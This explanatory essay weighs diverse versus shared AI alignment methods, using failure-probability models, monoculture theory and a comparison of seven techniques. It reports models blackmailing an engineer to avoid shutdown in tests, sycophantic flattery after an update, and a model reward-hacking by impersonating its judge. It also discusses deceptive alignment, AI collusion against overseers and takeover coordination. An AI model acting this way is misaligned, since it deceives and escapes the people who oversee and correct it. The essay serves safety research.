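# Should AI developers use different alignment methods or converge on shared best practice?

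## What alignment methods are, and what it means for them to differ or converge

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend, and an alignment technique is a training or design method for doing this. A company that builds large AI models can develop its own techniques or adopt best practice, meaning whatever method or procedure the field currently regards as having the best evidence behind it. Developers converge when they come to use the same techniques, tests or procedures, whether by choice, by imitation or because a rule requires it. The opposite is methodological diversity, in which developers use techniques that differ in ways that affect how those techniques fail.

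If developers use different alignment methods, a flaw in one method is less likely to affect all of them at once, while sharing a well-tested method makes it less likely that any of them is using a bad one. Weighing these benefits against each other requires some knowledge of what alignment methods are in practice and how they fail.

### The standard training pipeline

Developers build most large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in the same sequence of stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes these stages. Developers first collect text and other material from across the internet and clean it, removing duplicates and some harmful content. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its internal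 connection strengths, or weights, when it makes mistakes. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but often behaves erratically and follows instructions poorly.

Further training turns the base model into an assistant. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI does this for ChatGPT. The company first uses supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model responds to a prompt, and OpenAI rates the responses and updates the weights to make highly rated ones more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The ratings combine several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

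Such ratings traditionally come from human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict what human raters would prefer, and use its predictions as the signal. Bengio and colleagues call RLHF the "principal paradigm" for fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces or supplements the raters with an AI evaluator that applies a written set of principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is a document of this kind, and sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, intends for its models.

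A case from Anthropic illustrates how developers train in one particular behaviour. In 2025 the company reported that models from across the industry sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional test scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced the failure in Claude largely to a gap in its safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of chat conversations, whereas in the test scenarios the model acted on its own with software tools. The researchers then worked on each stage of the pipeline:

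- They trained a base model further on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.
- They fine-tuned a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and resisted it. The average failure rate over three tests (blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.
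- They added descriptions of software tools to the exercises for reinforcement learning, even though the tasks did not call for tools. This also reduced the failures substantially.

Small details of procedure made a large difference. The most efficient set of examples consisted of conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma they face. The researchers had a Claude model rewrite each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the failure rate was 19% instead of about 1%. So two companies that both report "supervised fine-tuning for safety" may get very different results, and it is not obvious how similar their procedures must be to count as the same method.

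### How safeguards fail, separately and together

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) defines a failure mode as any circumstance in which a technique has a real chance of not keeping a system safe. Engineers more often use the term for the way a component fails. One failure mode of RLHF arises when a model's work becomes too difficult for people to judge. Raters may want to reward only true statements, but they cannot do so if they can't tell which statements are true.

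Dung and Mai hold that every technique has failure modes, and the usual response in safety engineering is to use several safeguards at once. In *Defense in depth*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes this approach as building independent and redundant layers so that safety never depends on only one. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI system that combines a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and content monitors.

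The benefit of having several protections depends mostly on whether they are independent. The glossary of the international nuclear agency, the IAEA, defines a common-cause failure as the failure of at least two parts of an installation "due to a single specific event or cause". A well-known case is the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. As Gil recounts in *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi*, the earthquake brought down the power lines, and the tsunami then flooded the diesel generators, some of the backup batteries and the systems operators used to monitor the reactors. The plant had several kinds of protection, but too many of them were exposed to the same flood, and three reactor cores melted.

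Something similar happened on a much smaller scale at OpenAI in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Before release, the update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead with the release. It began to withdraw the update within days. OpenAI's user trials rely partly on the same kind of thumbs ratings that were used in the training, so the trial was poorly suited to catching a fault that those ratings had probably helped to cause.

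### Three levels of diversity

Alignment methods can differ at three levels: between the safeguards around one system, between the techniques different developers use, and between the approaches the research field pursues. People discussing diversity in AI safety often conflate these levels, but diversity at one does not imply diversity at another.

If every developer surrounded its model with the same filters and monitors that Bengio and colleagues list, each system would have a variety of safeguards, but every developer would have the same set. A trick that got past the whole combination at one company would probably get past it at the others.

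Suppose one developer relies on RLHF alone and another relies on Scientist AI, a proposal to build systems that explain observations and answer questions but do not pursue goals. Their methods differ about as much as methods can, but neither system has a second safeguard if the first fails. The number of companies also does not show that their methods differ. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

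Finally, alignment methods can vary much more in research than in practice. Researchers proposed two well-known alternatives to plain human feedback in 2018. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier parts for weaker AI systems, and training then passes their combined skill on to a stronger system. Dung and Mai knew of no leading system trained with either method, while RLHF was a default ingredient in many models. They attribute the absence of iterated amplification to the human work it requires, since a person would have to break down every task.

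These levels also protect against different risks. Layers of protection around one system reduce the chance that it does harm. Differences between developers reduce the chance that all systems fail together, but this helps little if one system's failure can cause a catastrophe that the working systems cannot contain. Variety in research provides replacements for methods that stop working. Dung and Mai recommend keeping some methods in reserve in case, for example, systems trained with current methods begin to resist shutdown.

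### Rules about process and rules about method

Convergence can mean that developers share alignment techniques, or only that they share procedures. A method standard requires a particular technique, such as RLHF. A process standard sets rules for testing, reporting, auditing or documentation but leaves the choice of technique open. For example, it might require developers to test for sycophancy before every release and publish the results.

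The distinction draws on older categories from the study of regulation, which *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) sets out. Prescriptive regulation sets specific rules for behaviour, technology or processes. Performance-based regulation specifies a result and lets the firm decide how to reach it. Management-based regulation requires firms to evaluate the risks they create and make their own plans to manage them. These categories don't match the distinction exactly, since a very detailed rule about how to run a test is prescriptive but doesn't specify how to train the model.

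Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue for the management-based approach, which they compare to a leash, over fixed barriers. According to the Society for Risk Analysis's summary in *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025), they argue that AI is too varied for prescriptive rules to work well. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) treats the choice as one of degree, to be made separately for each practice. It considers how much detail legislation, regulation and voluntary standards should specify for each of nine safety practices from a UK government paper. The main current rules, such as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, mostly concern process.

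Developers can probably sometimes follow a uniform process while using different methods, but a shared test also gives them all the same target to train against. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios close to their own blackmail test lowered the measured failure rate without improving behaviour on held-out measures. The released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and reached a blackmail rate near zero, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. If a regulator required all developers to pass one fixed test, many might converge on whatever training passes it with the least effort, and the test would then be less informative about each of them. This is a stronger argument for varying the tests and keeping some of them secret than for not requiring tests.

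### The two cases

The argument for using different alignment methods is that any method may have flaws nobody has found yet. Testing can show which technique does best on known problems, but it cannot rule out an undiscovered weakness in the one that everyone would then adopt. Anthropic's chat-based safety training was sufficient for models used mostly for chat, but its gap mattered once models began to act with tools. If all developers share a technique, such a gap affects all their models at about the same time, and nobody has a working alternative. Developers acting sensibly on their own will not necessarily avoid this. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), as summarised in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off, because the errors coincide. Similarly, a developer that copies the leader may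 make its own system safer while making AI systems as a whole more vulnerable to a shared failure. It can therefore make sense to support a technique with a somewhat worse record if it fails under different conditions, as Dung and Mai conclude for research priorities.

The case for convergence starts from the least careful developer. If one badly aligned system could do catastrophic harm, safety depends on the least careful developer capable of building one, and excellent work elsewhere does not make up for its failures. Good alignment practice also depends on details that are hard to discover. Anthropic's obvious first attempt hardly helped, and leaving out one editing step undid most of the gain from its best one. A late or careless developer working alone will probably repeat mistakes that others have already corrected, but it can avoid them by following the published procedure. Any developer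 may also reuse Claude's constitution, which Anthropic released under a Creative Commons CC0 licence (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*). Bengio and colleagues find that risk management varies greatly even among leading companies, so there is plenty of room for improvement. Much of the difference between developers may come from careless ones leaving out what careful ones do. Nor is a method safer merely because it is different, since an untried method has failure modes too, and fewer people have looked for them.

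The disagreement sharpens as more developers become able to build powerful systems. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which keeps the number of developers small. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, makes part of the work much cheaper. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly fine-tuned one strong model this way for about $10,000, excluding pretraining costs.

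Each new developer adds another chance that somebody fails, which strengthens the case for raising minimum standards. New developers also reduce the chance that everybody fails, but only to the extent that their failures are not correlated with those of existing developers. Distillation makes correlated failures more likely, because a developer that trains on the outputs of another company's model may inherit that model's flaws along with its strengths. If fifty developers all distilled their models from the same three systems, any of the fifty could fail through carelessness, but they might have no more than three separate methods among them.

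## Probability models of shared and separate failure

A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether developers fail separately or together. Suppose that n developers each build a powerful AI system, and that each system has the same probability p of being badly aligned. Joint failure means that all n systems are badly aligned, and at-least-one failure means that one or more are.

Each of n developers fails with probability p. If the failures are independent, knowing that one developer has failed does not change the odds for the rest, and the chance that all n fail is pⁿ. The chance that all n succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If the failures always coincide, either every developer fails or none does, so the chance that all fail and the chance that at least one fails are both p.

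With five developers, the figures are:

| How failures occur | Each developer's chance of failing | All five fail | At least one fails | Expected number of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 10% | 0.001% | 41% | 0.5 |
| Always together | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.5 |
| Separately | 5% | 0.00003% | 23% | 0.25 |
| Always together | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.25 |

Suppose five developers use separate techniques, each with an independent 10% chance of failing. They all switch to a better technique that has a 5% chance of failing, and it fails either for all of them or for none. Each developer halves its own risk, and the chance of at least one failure falls from 41% to 5%, but the chance that all five fail rises from 0.001% to 5%.

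Only part of the fall from 41% to 5% comes from the technique being better. If the five developers each reached 5% risk by separate routes, the chance of at least one failure would be 23%. The rest of the fall, from 23% to 5%, occurs because the failures now coincide, which makes no single developer safer. Sharing can lower the chance of at least one failure even if the shared technique is worse than the ones it replaces. A shared technique that failed 20% of the time would reduce that chance from 41% to 20% but double the expected number of failures.

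That expected number is n × p however the failures are correlated, because each developer adds p to the average. Correlation only changes how the failures are distributed. If five developers each have a 10% risk and always fail together, there is a 90% chance that none fail and a 10% chance that all five do. If they fail independently, it is much more likely that only one or two fail.

If harm is proportional to the number of failures, correlation between failures does not change the expected harm. Badly aligned systems that each give poor medical advice to their own users might be an example, and in that case all five developers should use the better technique. Diversity matters only where harm is not proportional. If harm grew with the square of the number of failures, a 10% risk of failure per developer would give an expected harm of 0.7 units for separate failures and 2.5 for shared ones.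 If the first failure caused all the harm, the expected harm would be 0.41 units for separate failures and 0.1 for shared ones, so sharing a technique would be better.

### Can sound systems contain a failed one?

Using different alignment methods helps if the sound systems can contain a failed one, and convergence helps if any single failure is a disaster. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) gave economists terms for such cases. Under a weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines the level of protection, as when a dike around an island is only as good as its lowest stretch. Under a best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and one success is enough.

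AI may well lie somewhere between these extremes. Let u be the probability that a failure at some but not all of the five developers becomes a catastrophe, and assume that a failure at all five always does. With separate techniques and a 10% risk each, the chance of catastrophe is about 0.41 × u. With the better shared technique, it is 5%. The two risks are equal when u is about 12%, so on these numbers separate techniques are preferable only if the systems that haven't failed contain at least 88% of partial failures.

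*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Barak, 2025) argues that the damage a misaligned agent can do depends on its power relative to others. North Korea's present arsenal, which includes an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs, might have let it rule the world 200 years ago, but today it is a poor and isolated state. Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, expects misaligned AI to be contained in a similar way, provided that far more intelligence, measured roughly in computing power, works on defence than on attack. Greater intelligence helps both sides, and very large attacks probably require disproportionately more resources than small ones. Aligned systems would also tend to discover dangerous technologies first, which would leave time to prepare. He therefore rejects Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that at some level of technology civilisation is devastated by default.

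Several readers disagreed in replies to *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* on LessWrong. One objected that every dangerous technology is a separate source of risk, and that defenders would have to deal with all of them within a few years. The formula for at least one failure applies here too, with technologies in place of developers. If defence against each of ten technologies has an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 40%.

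In another reply, a commenter raised mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which immune systems might not recognise. The commenter thought that about 50 experts intent on maximum damage could in principle build them, and that the bacteria would most likely kill the majority of humans. Someone else expected that they would be too hard to build and could ultimately be countered. Barak answered that he was not claiming guaranteed safety. He was imagining a misaligned side that is completely dominated, as North Korea is by the United States, rather than a near equal, as Russia is in nuclear weapons.

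This dispute is mostly about attack and defence, and neither side has much direct evidence. Even if Barak is right, his argument depends on most of the world's AI power being aligned, which would no longer be true after a shared failure. One LessWrong reply predicted that if alignment fails, different systems will end up misaligned for the same reason. The size of the developers whose alignment succeeds also matters more than their number. If one company ran 80% of the world's AI computing power, its failure alone would leave most of that power misaligned, and four small competitors with excellent alignment could do little about it.

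### Failures that are partly shared

In practice failures are neither fully independent nor fully shared. Suppose that the five developers use separate techniques, but that a common cause, such as a flaw in data they all train on, strikes all of them with probability 2%. To keep each developer's total risk at 10%, let r be its chance of failing for its own reasons when the common cause does not strike. Then 0.02 + 0.98r = 0.1, which gives r ≈ 8.2%. The two events now have these probabilities:

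- All five fail: 0.02 + 0.98r⁵ ≈ 2%.
- At least one fails: 1 − 0.98(1 − r)⁵ ≈ 36%.

Joint failure is now about 2,000 times more likely than under full independence, although four-fifths of each developer's risk is still independent. A small shared weakness therefore removes most of the protection that diversity offers against joint failure. It hardly reduces the chance of at least one failure, which diversity increases. With fifty developers, the probability of joint failure would still be 2%, and at least one failure would be almost certain. Finding and removing one common weakness would do more to prevent joint failure than adding any number of developers.

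The assumption that users of one technique always fail together is also too simple, because they differ in staff, data and care. One company may get a detail right that another misses, such as the editing step in Anthropic's safety training, so sharing a technique makes developers much less alike than sharing the skill to apply it. Suppose that five developers use the better technique, which has a 3% chance of an inherent flaw, and that each developer's own mistakes bring its total risk to 5%. The chance that all five fail is then about 3%, and the chance that at least one fails is about 13%. If they always failed together, both would be 5%.

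With both corrections, convergence still looks better over most of the range. Separate techniques with a 2% common cause are better than the stronger technique with imperfect execution only if sound systems contain at least about 96% of partial failures. The inputs are invented, and a smaller quality gap between the techniques would lower that threshold, but the exercise shows how good containment has to be to offset a large difference in quality.

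Only some differences in execution protect against joint failure. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold analyse k models that learn to classify cases. If each model learns from its own independent data, and a single model gets a given case wrong with probability q, all k get it wrong with probability qᵏ. Developers who share one dataset do not automatically get this protection. Another training run on the same data may avoid an error that came from random choices in the first run, but it will hardly help if the error came from the data.

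One example is a rare group of people missing by chance from the training data. If the group is 1 in 1,000 of the population, a random sample of 1,000 people contains none of its members about 37% of the time. Every model trained on such a sample may then treat the group wrongly, however many are trained. A sample of 5,000 misses the group less than 1% of the time. Likewise, repeating Anthropic's chat-based safety training in separate runs would not have supplied the missing examples of a model using tools.

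### The monoculture argument from hiring

The calculations so far treat shared failure as a rare event. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show that sharing an algorithm can make outcomes worse even when nothing unusual happens. They study two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. The firms go in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

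In a small example of this mechanism, firms rank one outstanding candidate, Ana, and two ordinary ones. A firm's own evaluation produces the true order 50% of the time and a random order otherwise, so it ranks Ana first about 67% of the time. The algorithm produces the true order 70% of the time and a random order otherwise, so it ranks her first 80% of the time.

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two people on a single list. Ana is not hired if that list puts her last, which has a probability of 0.3 × 1/3, or 10%. If both use their own evaluations, they miss her only if the firm that goes first prefers someone else (probability 1/3) and the other firm then ranks the remaining ordinary candidate above her (probability 1/4). The chance of both mistakes is 1/12, or about 8%.

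Each firm nevertheless does better with the algorithm, whatever its competitor does. If the competitor uses the algorithm, adopting it too raises a firm's chance of hiring Ana from 41% to 45%. If the competitor doesn't, adopting it raises the chance from 46% to 54%. So both firms adopt it and end up with a 45% chance, slightly below the 46% they would have if neither used it. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

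Their theorem is more general. However accurate the firms' own evaluations are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose to use, even though they would hire better people on average if neither used it. This holds under two conditions on how rankings err. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice on either list is better on average than the second choice on the same list. Second, the firm that hires second does better when the first firm chooses less accurately.

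The effect of sharing an algorithm is usually small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's cases with three candidates, sharing reduces the total quality of the people hired by about 4%. In a case with three firms, it lowers each firm's average result from 0.552 to 0.551. The effect also depends on the kind of error. In one standard model of ranking, sharing has no effect, and in another, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its competitor than by using an equally accurate independent one. If the algorithm is much better than the firms' own judgment, sharing it is best for everyone. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the possible loss in a hiring market of this kind and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

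Raghavan and the philosopher Brian Hedden later rejected two common objections to monoculture in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). The exclusion objection is that a person rejected by a shared algorithm will be rejected everywhere. They answer that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether firms share an algorithm or use different ones, and that the next firm can hire the runner-up from the last. The agency objection is that a single algorithm leaves people too little room to improve their prospects, or is too easy to game. They find that monoculture can increase or reduce each of these effects, depending on how the system works.

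Hedden and Raghavan take two other objections more seriously. The first is that several independent evaluations contain more information than a single one of the same quality, as in the example with Ana. The second is that a shared system may explore too little. They imagine people who repeatedly choose between two options with unknown payoffs and always pick the one with the better record so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, people stop choosing it and never find out that it was better. If several groups keep separate records, all of them would need the same bad luck to miss it. Hedden and Raghavan prove that over a long enough period the separate groups are more likely to identify the better option.

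Even so, Hedden and Raghavan do not think either objection is decisive, because a single system can combine many evaluations. In their simulations, 1,000 candidates applied to firms that saw noisy estimates of each candidate's quality. When all firms used the average of everyone's estimates (an "ensemble"), they hired slightly better people than when each firm used its own estimate. Firms sharing one ordinary estimate did worst. In a simulation of repeated hiring, the ensemble brought the total quality of the people hired much closer to the best possible than separate systems did. But building an ensemble may require someone to repeat the work of every separate evaluator, and Hedden and Raghavan are unsure how often this is practical. They also note that separate evaluators make correlated errors, which reduces the advantage of keeping them separate.

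### What carries over to alignment

The specific paradox in hiring does not apply to AI developers. It arises because two firms cannot hire the same person, so the firm that goes second has to choose someone lower on a ranking that may be wrong. AI developers can all use the best technique at the same time.

The conflict between private and collective interest carries over, because a developer that adopts a safer shared technique has no particular reason to count the increase in joint failure, whose harm falls mostly on other people. The reassuring results about the size of the loss help little here, because they measure the total quality of the people hired. That total has no threshold past which several bad choices together become a catastrophe, and in the example with five developers, joint failure becomes 5,000 times more likely.

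The worry about exploration is probably stronger for alignment than for hiring. Firms can't all hire the same favourite, so some have to try other people. Nothing similar forces AI developers to try other techniques, and if one promising method does badly in an early test, all of them may drop it. Hedden and Raghavan regard their result on exploration as a strong reason for separate systems in settings where everyone is free to make the same choice. They add that a little experimentation or variety often prevents the problem, so a few dissenting developers may be enough. Research funders can also pay for exploration directly.

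The closest equivalent of an ensemble is a set of safeguards that every developer uses together. Suppose two safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently of each other, and harm occurs only if both fail. If all five developers use this pair, and it always works or fails for all of them at once, the probability that all five fail and the probability that at least one fails are both 1%. Both probabilities are lower than if the developers shared the single technique with a 5% risk. Joint failure is still 1,000 times more likely than with five separate techniques, but the chance of at least one failure is 1% instead of 41%.

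So developers can converge on a shared practice and still have diversity, as long as that practice includes varied safeguards. But safeguards that fail separately are hard to find, and they can also be hard to combine. A company can run two monitors and stop the model if either raises an alarm, but it cannot simply average two ways of training a model's values and expect the result to have the strengths of both.

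### Intelligent adversaries

Some critics think that calculations of this kind are misleading when the threat is intelligent. Unlike a flood, a hacker or a misaligned AI system may look for weak points, and a capable one could cause simultaneous failures that would almost never coincide by accident. If so, independence under ordinary conditions is not evidence of independence in the cases that matter most.

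The objection is correct when the adversary can choose when to act. Suppose that a monitor and an output filter are each down in 10% of hours, independently of each other. A random fault has a 1% chance of occurring when both are down. An adversary that can see the state of both can wait for such an hour, and has a 95% chance of getting one within 300 hours. But an adversary that can't see them, and loses its access after one failed attempt, has only a 1% chance of acting when both are down.

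Independent safeguards therefore remain useful against an intelligent opponent if their state is hidden and failed attempts have consequences. Barak makes a related argument for detecting misuse as well as refusing harmful requests. An attacker can keep asking until one request gets past a model's refusals, but has to avoid detection on every attempt. If a monitor notices one attempt in ten, the chance of making 50 attempts unnoticed is about 0.5%.

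For differences between developers, the attacker's workload is a more useful measure than probability. If five developers use the same technique, an attacker who finds one flaw can probably use it against all of them. If their techniques are unrelated, the attacker may need five separate flaws. Finding five may take about five times as much work as finding one, but not 100,000 times as much, so pⁿ greatly overstates the protection. Different techniques are still better than identical ones if the attacker has to defeat every developer. If defeating one is enough, the attacker will choose the weakest, and differences in quality make the weakest easier to defeat.

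The adversaries could also be the AI systems themselves. *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, discusses why AI systems may coordinate, so that many fail at once instead of just one. Misaligned systems from different companies might cooperate even if their training had gone wrong for unrelated reasons. Different alignment methods would then help only if some of them worked, and if the systems trained with those methods refused to take part and were strong enough to resist. If a single misaligned system could defeat every safeguard and every other AI system, the only probability that mattered would be the chance that anyone builds it.

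## Which failure conditions alignment techniques share

Whether two techniques can back each other up depends on whether they fail under the same conditions. Dung and Mai tried to work this out for seven techniques and seven failure modes, and they know of no earlier attempt. Their analysis appeared as a preprint in October 2025 and in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI in July 2026.

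### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

RLHF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) and weak-to-strong generalisation all fit easily into the standard training pipeline. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a less capable supervisor labels examples for a more capable model. The labels contain mistakes, but the stronger model may still learn the underlying pattern and outperform its supervisor. Experiments have found this effect on some tasks but not others.

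The other four techniques are less standard:

- In debate, training rewards whichever of the two AI systems persuades the judge. The method assumes that it is easier to argue for the truth than for a falsehood.
- In representation engineering, researchers look inside a model for patterns of activity that go with concepts such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken those patterns.
- In iterated amplification, a person divides each task among weaker AI systems, a stronger system learns from their combined work, and the cycle repeats.
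- Scientist AI would estimate how likely statements are to be true, without pursuing goals of its own. It could answer questions directly or check actions that another system proposes.

Dung and Mai consider how each technique would fare under seven conditions:

- Safety tax: the technique costs so much money or performance that developers are unwilling or unable to use it.
- Capability: AI systems become extremely capable, or their abilities jump suddenly.
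- Early deception: models start pretending to share their developers' goals early in training.
- Collusion: AI systems that are supposed to check one another cooperate against the people overseeing them.
- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas.
- Hard evaluation: judging a piece of work is not much easier than producing it.
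- Dangerous generalisation: a model behaves well in situations like those in its training and badly elsewhere.

In their table of results, shown here in words, "yes" means that a technique has the failure mode:

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
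| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

### Why the cheap techniques fail together

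RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have five failure modes in common. All three depend on a supervisor who can tell good work from bad, so they work less well when evaluation is hard. They also all adjust a model that learned most of its abilities in pretraining. If that model is already deceptive, it can give its supervisors what they want during training and act differently afterwards. The only difference in the table is that RLHF avoids collusion, because its feedback comes directly from people and no small group of raters has much influence over it.

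Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of these problems because they would replace the pipeline, including ordinary pretraining, where Dung and Mai say emergent misalignment originates. But iterated amplification requires a lot of human work, and Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than conventional models for the foreseeable future. Competing companies therefore have strong reasons not to use either method.

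Dung and Mai therefore single out combining debate with representation engineering, since both cost less and their weaknesses are nearly opposite. In debate, each system has an incentive to expose the other's deception, and honest strategies provably win under idealised assumptions. Representation engineering needs no judge or second AI system, so the difficulty of evaluation and the risk of collusion do not affect it. On paper, dangerous generalisation is the only failure mode that defeats both. Dung and Mai recommend research on whether debate can be added to the standard pipeline, perhaps in small amounts, with representation engineering applied on top.

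Dangerous generalisation affects every technique except Scientist AI because developers can train a model only on a sample of the situations it will meet. A model rewarded for honesty might learn to be honest only when its answers resemble those that raters checked. Similarly, when representation engineering is used to train a model against an internal sign of deception, the model may learn to deceive without showing that sign. Scientist AI avoids the problem in theory because its safety is supposed to come from having no goals, so it does not need alignment training that carries over to new situations.

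### How far to trust the table

The table's entries are judgements that Dung and Mai reached by argument, and they call their analysis exploratory and highly uncertain. Some entries also conflict with the paper's text, in both the preprint and the published version. The table lists iterated amplification as free of early deception and collusion, but Dung and Mai write that systems working on separate subtasks may be prone to both. The table marks capability as unclear for Scientist AI, but in the text they call it a failure mode, since even a system without goals could manipulate people or be open to misuse. The closing discussion describes representation engineering as safe from dangerous generalisation, which the table and the earlier text both list as one of its main weaknesses.

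The table also makes some techniques look more alike than they are, because a single "yes" can cover quite different problems. RLHF has a "yes" under capability because people cannot judge work far beyond their own abilities, and Dung and Mai say the speed of progress hardly matters. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have a "yes" because the current generation of models may be too weak to supervise the next after a sudden jump in abilities. If abilities rose far above the human level in small steps, RLHF would fail but the other two might keep working.

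Two techniques that both fail to prevent emergent misalignment could still result in different harms. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways, and that a low rate can hide large shifts in particular behaviours.

In other places the table understates the risk of failure. It has a "no" for debate under early deception, but that holds only if the debaters don't collude, and the table lists collusion as one of debate's failure modes. A deceptive model that argued both sides could leave its own deception unmentioned.

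Dung and Mai cover only training and design methods. They leave out monitoring, adversarial testing and governance, which they consider promising additional layers because these work so differently from training and design. A monitor that stops harmful actions could still help when a model's training has generalised badly, so a company's full set of safeguards may share fewer failure conditions than its training techniques do.

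### Debate in practice

Since Dung and Mai's analysis, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) have tried debate training at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In one version, the judge assessed each solution alone, as in ordinary RLAIF. In the other, the model being trained also played a critic, which earned more reward the less the judge accepted the solution.

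Under ordinary RLAIF, the model soon learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or a critic, and its accuracy later fell while its reward kept rising. This supports the "yes" for RLAIF under capability, which was based partly on the lack of evidence that a much weaker evaluator would suffice. With debate, accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%, and stayed near its peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3% accuracy.

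Debate training took moderately more effort. It needed more steps and was harder to run, partly because only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests a less demanding version. In its tests on programming and logic puzzles, a single critique gave the judge almost all the benefit of a longer debate. The "unclear" rating under safety tax can probably move towards "no", at least for tasks with checkable answers.

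However, the savings depend on replacing human judges with AI models, which may make debate less effective, though the evidence is mixed. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped in only three of five pairings of models. It worked when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people and AI models choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar science and technology. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%. With AI judges, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

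None of this tests the most valuable entry in debate's row, the "no" under early deception. Kenton and colleagues did instruct the model to give wrong answers, and training soon overrode the instruction. But the same happened without a critic, and an instruction is much easier to override than a learned goal. In early runs without length limits, the critic also won almost every time by exploiting the judge's bias toward long answers. The researchers think debate training leads players to fool the judge by default, unless developers restrict them.

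### Can later training remove emergent misalignment?

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) showed that models trained to write insecure code also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. In a talk about the work, Evans (2025) reported the effect even in models that had not been trained on human preferences, which fits the view that it originates in pretraining.

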